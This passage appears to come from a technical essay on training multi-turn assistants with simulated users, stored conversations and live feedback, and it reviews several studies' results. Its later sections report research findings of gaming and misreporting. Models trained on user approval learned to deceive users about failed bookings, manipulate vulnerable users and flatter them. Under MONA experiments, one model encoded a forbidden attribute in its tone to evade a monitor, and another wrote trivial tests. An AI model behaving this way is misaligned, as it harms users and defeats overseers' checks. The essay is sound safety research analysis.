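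Theorem 3.2 assumes a fixed policy, but training searches for policies that score well with the simulator, so it favours replies that the simulator overrates. A simulator that is accurate for the starting model may therefore be much less accurate for the trained one.

### A test with 283 people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants that differed only in who played the user. They trained every assistant from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using GRPO on conversations of up to five turns. Two language models, given a description of what the user wanted, rated each whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their ratings was the reward.

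All the main simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The simplest played a user with a given aim, following a prompt adapted from CollabLLM's. A second took its opening message from a real person and role-played the rest. A third also received a persona, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.

For the fourth simulator, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They followed the method of *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trained models on about 344,000 of these conversations to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The model's input is the conversation so far and a summary of the user's aim, and it also learns when to end the conversation. In training, its conversations also opened with real messages.

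Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants. In each of at least five turns, they saw a reply from each assistant, chose the better one and continued from it.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first (%) | 95% interval |
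|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs. untrained | 50.6 | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1 | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3 | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training against the role-playing model thus did not detectably benefit people. Participants often found the resulting assistant thorough but stiff, and its responses full of bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more attentive to context, though some thought its responses were too long.

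This is the best evidence so far that the choice of simulator matters to real users. However, each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so both assistants responded to a mixture of their own and the other's earlier turns. The study therefore measures which assistant writes the better next reply, but doesn't test how well either handles a whole conversation built on its own replies.

The study's role-playing simulator also differed from the fine-tuned one in two ways, since it invented both its opening messages and the later ones. A second test, WildBench, separates the two using 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes one reply to each, and three language models not used in training check the reply against about 11 requirements.

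| Training of the assistant | Wins against untrained (%) | Requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1 |
| Role-playing simulator | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| Role-playing, real opening message and personas | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| The same, with Qwen3-32B as the simulator | 63.3 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7B | 67.9 | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14B | 68.4 | 61.5 |
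| Fine-tuned simulator, 32B | 75.0 | 64.8 |
| Stored conversations, no simulator | 67.9 | 61.0 |

The fine-tuned 14B simulator leads the simplest role-playing simulator by 7.9 points in requirements met. Real opening messages account for 3.0 of those points, and fine-tuning adds the other 4.9. Real openings may therefore also explain part of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage in the human study. Its lead over the simplest role-playing simulator was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Repeating the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant produced the same ranking of simulators.

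### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Suh and colleagues overstate the evidence for a contrast when they conclude that larger fine-tuned simulators produce better assistants but larger role-playing ones don't. When they increased the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant trained with the larger simulator beat the one trained with the smaller 56.8 percent of the time. For a role-playing Qwen3 model, the corresponding increase gave a win rate of 53.3 percent, with an interval that just excludes 50. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so the two gains may not differ. Even with fine-tuning, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference (51.9 percent).

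A more capable model is not necessarily a more realistic user. Replacing the role-playing Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of the same size did not improve the resulting assistant, even though the Qwen3 model does much better on general benchmarks. The role-playing simulators also almost never ended a conversation themselves, while the fine-tuned one usually did so at about the right point. Some other measures of realism, such as average word length, were unrelated to the resulting assistant's quality.

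The assistants also talked to simulators they had not trained with. The scores below are the judges' ratings from 0 to 100. No assistant trained with the simulator in the last row, which was fine-tuned on newer WildChat conversations, mostly with later GPT models.

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with role-playing, real opening and personas | Trained on stored conversations | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
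|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 87.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on newer data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 |

All the trained assistants look about equally good with the role-playing user, but with a fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on pure role-play scores almost 10 points below the best one. A developer who tests an assistant only with its training simulator would miss this gap.

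Suh and colleagues propose such cross-tests as a cheap substitute for studies with people. The tests correctly rank the two trained assistants from the human study. But even with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on pure role-play scores 12 points above the untrained one, while people had no preference between those two. The ratings resemble the training reward, so some of the apparent improvement probably comes from the assistant learning to please the judges.

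Errors may also compound over a conversation. When a fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with it had a larger lead over the one trained with a role-playing user in longer conversations. When a role-playing model played the user, the gap stayed roughly constant. However, this compares conversations that ended after different numbers of turns, rather than early and late turns of the same conversations. Long conversations may simply involve harder requests or less satisfied users.

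### Stored conversations without a simulator

In an appendix, Suh and colleagues report a comparison that bears directly on whether interactive training is necessary. They trained another copy of the assistant on stored WildChat conversations, using the same judges and algorithm. A conversation with $n$ assistant turns gave $n$ examples. For each example, this copy wrote a reply to the stored history, and the judges scored the reply immediately. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written the earlier assistant turns, and real people had written all the user turns.

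On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0 percent of the requirements, compared with 61.5 percent for the one trained with the fine-tuned 14B simulator. It won 49.3 percent of direct comparisons between the two, with a margin of 2.8 points. It also beat all three assistants trained with a role-playing 14B Qwen2.5 model, winning between 57.3 and 63.0 percent of comparisons. So training on real users' messages with another model's replies worked better than training on the learner's own replies with an unrealistic user.

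WildBench favours the assistant trained on stored conversations, as Suh and colleagues acknowledge. Each test item requires one reply to a fixed history written by others, which is the task that assistant was trained on. WildBench can't detect covariate shift, because no assistant has to continue from its own earlier replies, and it gives no credit for a question that would have helped later in the conversation.

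The cross-tests have the opposite bias. They favour interactive training because they rate whole conversations with a simulated user, which is what that training optimizes. On these tests, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator led the one trained on stored conversations by only 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100, although training on its own histories and a reward for the whole conversation should both have helped it. The assistant trained with the 32B simulator did better, meeting 64.8 percent of WildBench requirements against 61.0 percent for the one trained on stored conversations, even though WildBench favours the latter. The 283 people did not compare the assistant trained on stored conversations, so it is still unknown how it would do against the others with real users, which is the comparison that matters most.

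The fine-tuned simulator also faces covariate shift. It learned from people's replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but as the learner changes, the simulator has to answer replies unlike any in its data. Suh and colleagues suggest branching from real conversations and simulating only the next few turns. This keeps the simulator near familiar histories, but those histories again contain another model's replies, so the original mismatch returns. Simulating only a few turns also hides any benefit that takes longer to appear. Developers could instead retrain the simulator on conversations between people and the updated assistant, much as DAgger collects new labels, but this requires the human data that simulation was supposed to replace.

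### Learning from real users

A company with a released assistant can train each version on real users' conversations with the previous one. The histories are then nearly on-policy, and the company doesn't need to simulate users. But it gets only one continuation of each conversation, so it can't compare two rollouts from the same history the way REFUEL does. Most users also give no rating, so the company has to infer one from what they write next.

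Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message directly. They take a history $s_h$, the reply $y_h$ and the user's answer $x_{h+1}$, then show the model that answer as a hint and ask how probable each token of the old reply is now. With $y_{h,i}$ for the $i$-th token and $y_{h,<i}$ for those before it, the advantage of a token is

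$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_{h,i} \mid s_h,\, x_{h+1},\, y_{h,<i})}{\pi(y_{h,i} \mid s_h,\, y_{h,<i})}$$

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words, so training discourages them. The method doesn't need a reward model or a second reply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the method to 14,000 WildChat conversations, which yielded about 50,000 such exchanges. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark scores, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1 percent) but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Other models had written the replies, and their token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers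 could not correct for the difference between those models and the one being trained, and they accepted a biased objective. The method also accounts for only the next message. The benchmarks mostly consist of single requests and do not show whether the models became better at long conversations.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns users' complaints into preference pairs. A model revises its reply based on the user's next message, and DPO trains it to prefer the revision, given a summary of that user's tastes. In WildChat, users tried again with some feedback in 26.5 percent of their messages, and in 83 percent after the fifth turn. So real users late in a conversation are mostly correcting the assistant, which a cooperative model playing the user seldom does.

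To avoid training on GPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B write new assistant turns, so the users' complaints were about replies no longer in the conversation. For mathematics, they used simulated users who pointed to the faulty step, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. They found that filtering the noisy conversations was essential.

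Companies have also trained models on live users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a message a "Love" reaction. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, versions trained with more weight on this prediction received more "Love" reactions. The most heavily optimized version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people react warmly to a friendly goodbye.

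*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that most released versions of its chat models for social conversation raised engagement significantly. Version 11 increased engagement breadth by 4.5 percent and depth by 18.2 percent. With version 12, the win rate according to a reward model trained on user traffic rose above 70 percent, but actual engagement fell. Live tests reveal such errors but are slow, so developers look for ways to predict their results.

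*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) uses predicted engagement to choose between training checkpoints of a deployed assistant. In 113 comparisons from later live experiments, the raw score of an engagement classifier predicted the wrong direction 31 times, while a calibrated combination of measures never did. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest predicted engagement is a mild form of training on engagement, even if no reward model uses users' reactions. Predicting engagement more accurately also doesn't show whether people came back because the assistant helped them.

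### Gaining by changing the user

If the reward depends on the user, a model can raise it by changing what the user believes or wants. Suppose the assistant tells the owner of the broken printer that such faults can rarely be fixed. The owner now expects little and may give a high rating even if the printer only half works. If that rating is the final reward, the discouraging reply has a high Q-value, and REFUEL would make it more likely. Better credit assignment doesn't help, because the Q-value correctly predicts a reward that is itself wrong. If the reward were 1 only when the printer works and 0 otherwise, lowering the owner's expectations would not increase it.

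Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce such strategies. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users in four kinds of situation. The users gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the model on the most positive and most negative conversations, then repeated the process.

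| Situation | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| A tool for booking travel fails | 2 | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about doing something harmful | 2 | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks about politics | 1 | To agree with extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all cases, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the first situation, Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which only 2 percent of the users responded well to bad advice. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. It then showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

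The attempted remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data did little to stop the assistant from encouraging harmful habits, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

These experiments, which included no real users, are stronger evidence about rewarding a model for users' approval than about rewarding it for the effects of its replies on later turns. In two of the four situations the model replies only once, so it never benefits from changing a later turn. The clearest case of future reward is the undecided user, who has a good experience after the harmful act and then rates later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also tried horizons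 of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was unstable, and they suspect that their method was too weak to exploit the longer horizon.

A milder version of this problem has since occurred with real users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal, among other changes. In a passage that Willison (2025) highlights on his blog, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

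### Limiting optimization to one reply

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive to set up later rewards. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The learner maximizes only the score of its next step, which in dialogue would be a single reply. Its score has two parts:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_h, y_h) = r^{I}(s_h, y_h) + r^{A}(s_h, y_h)$$

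Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the reply will be later. The overseer, which may be a person or a model, must judge the plan without observing its outcome. An assistant can still learn to ask questions if the overseer expects them to help later, but it gains nothing from a strategy whose benefits the overseer can't foresee.

In one MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten version alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English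 applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. Both experiments had only two steps. A longer experiment in a small grid world showed the same pattern, and cheating became more likely as the optimization horizon grew.

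The most important result for dialogue came when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with a rollout. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the outcome became the score for the rewritten application. The learner again encoded nationality in its tone, because the frozen model responded to that tone. CollabLLM and REFUEL score replies the same way, with a simulated user in the rollout. MONA therefore rules out the relative future reward that REFUEL trains on.

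When each reply is trained on the overseer's score, the learner can still generate whole conversations itself, which would remove the covariate shift. But it can no longer use outcomes for credit assignment. In the meeting example, this might not matter. 90 percent of users answer the question clearly, and an overseer who knows the other probabilities would rate the question above a guess as long as they believed the figure was more than 40 percent. In the grid world, training also worked despite a good deal of noise in the overseer's foresight, although very poor foresight required a longer horizon.

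MONA could perform substantially worse in less obvious cases. In the teaching experiment from *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, the "reward" baseline resembled MONA because its judge had to predict how a conversation would go. All the multi-turn methods beat this baseline, but they also differed from it in other ways, and the judge was another language model, so the result is only a rough indication. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will miss good strategies that surprise people. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder.

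MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy. It would not have prevented the flattery in Williams and colleagues' one-reply conversations, where agreeing with the user earns approval immediately. An assistant could still learn to mislead the overseer about a reply's future value.

OpenAI took the opposite approach after the GPT-4o episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could discourage flattery that users later regret, which MONA can't do on its own, but it would also reward slow changes in what users expect or want. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it might reduce performance and the risks were still limited. They advised developers to improve monitoring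 first, and warned that a capable model trained against a monitor may learn to evade it.
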